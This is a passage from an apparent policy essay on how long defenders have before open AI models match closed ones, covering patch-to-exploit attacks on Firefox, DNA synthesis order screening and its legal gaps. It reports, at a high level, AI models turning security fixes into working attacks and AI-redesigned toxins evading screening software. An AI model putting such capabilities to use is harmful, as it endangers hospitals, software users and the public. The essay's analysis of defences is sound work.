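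But publishing a fix can increase the risk to anyone who hasn't installed it, since attackers can study the fix to learn what the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Anthropic had found that Mythos Preview could do similar work on Firefox and Windows. An attacker with last year's model may therefore not need to find any flaws, because the published fixes reveal the ones that defenders found with the newest model.

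Whether four months is enough depends on who has to act. A browser company can write a fix in days and send it to most users automatically. A hospital may have a scanner running old software that only the manufacturer can update. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang does. Open models can also help defenders. The same article reports that Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

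For biology, four months is too short. The first covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, and that was unusually fast. Scher and colleagues also argue that some attacks may always be cheaper than the defence against them, and give biological weapons as a possible example.

Targeted oversight can make the warning longer. The published lags generally run from the release of a closed model to the release of an open one that matches it. If officials learn during training or internal testing what a model can do, they also gain the time before its release. They could also ask a developer to give hospitals and software companies access first, or to wait before publishing weights. Z.ai's voluntary delay lasted only two weeks, and The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models doesn't appear to cover open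 ones.

All of this depends on someone using the time. A government that received a perfect report about a new hacking model but did nothing for four months would be no safer than one without the report.

### Reply three: watch a later physical step

The best example of a physical step that officials can watch is the purchase of DNA. Someone who wanted to make a dangerous virus or toxin from a digital design would usually order the DNA from a company that makes it, and many of these companies screen their orders:

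1. A customer sends in the sequence they want.
2. Software compares it with sequences from known pathogens and toxins.
3. If there is a match, a biologist looks at the order, and the company checks who the customer is and why they need it.
4. The company fills the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities.

This kind of check works equally well whether the customer used a stolen model, a small biological design tool or no AI at all. It also involves far fewer people than device monitoring, and nearly all of them are scientists who expect to answer questions about dangerous materials.

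The main weakness is incomplete coverage. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, agree to screen their orders, but by a common estimate they have about 80% of the market. As with the spammers' banks, a customer refused by one supplier can try another. Laboratories can also buy desktop machines that make DNA, and no company sees those sequences unless the machine itself screens them.

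The law has not closed these gaps. A 2024 American framework required researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, but it didn't cover customers who use their own money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain's guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, but they are not yet binding.

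AI can also make the screening less reliable. In October 2025, researchers from Microsoft and other organisations reported in the journal *Science* that they had used AI tools to redesign known toxins. The new sequences were different enough that screening software missed many of them. The team didn't make any of the toxins, so it couldn't say how many would have worked. It warned the software's makers before publishing, and their updated programs caught all but a few per cent of the designs that seemed most likely to be dangerous.

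This result is fairly encouraging because researchers found the weakness first and the companies fixed most of it. It also shows how the second and third replies can support each other. Officials who learn that a new model is good at redesigning proteins can have the screening software tested against it before the model spreads.

Screening would be much stronger if every supplier had to do it. A law requiring this would be targeted oversight at a chokepoint in biology instead of AI, and it would make sense even if AI progress stopped.

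Cyberattacks have no comparable step, because attackers don't need special materials that a supplier could refuse to sell. Once a capable hacking model is available to download, the only protection left is the security of the systems it is used to attack, and many of those belong to organisations that can't fix them within four months.
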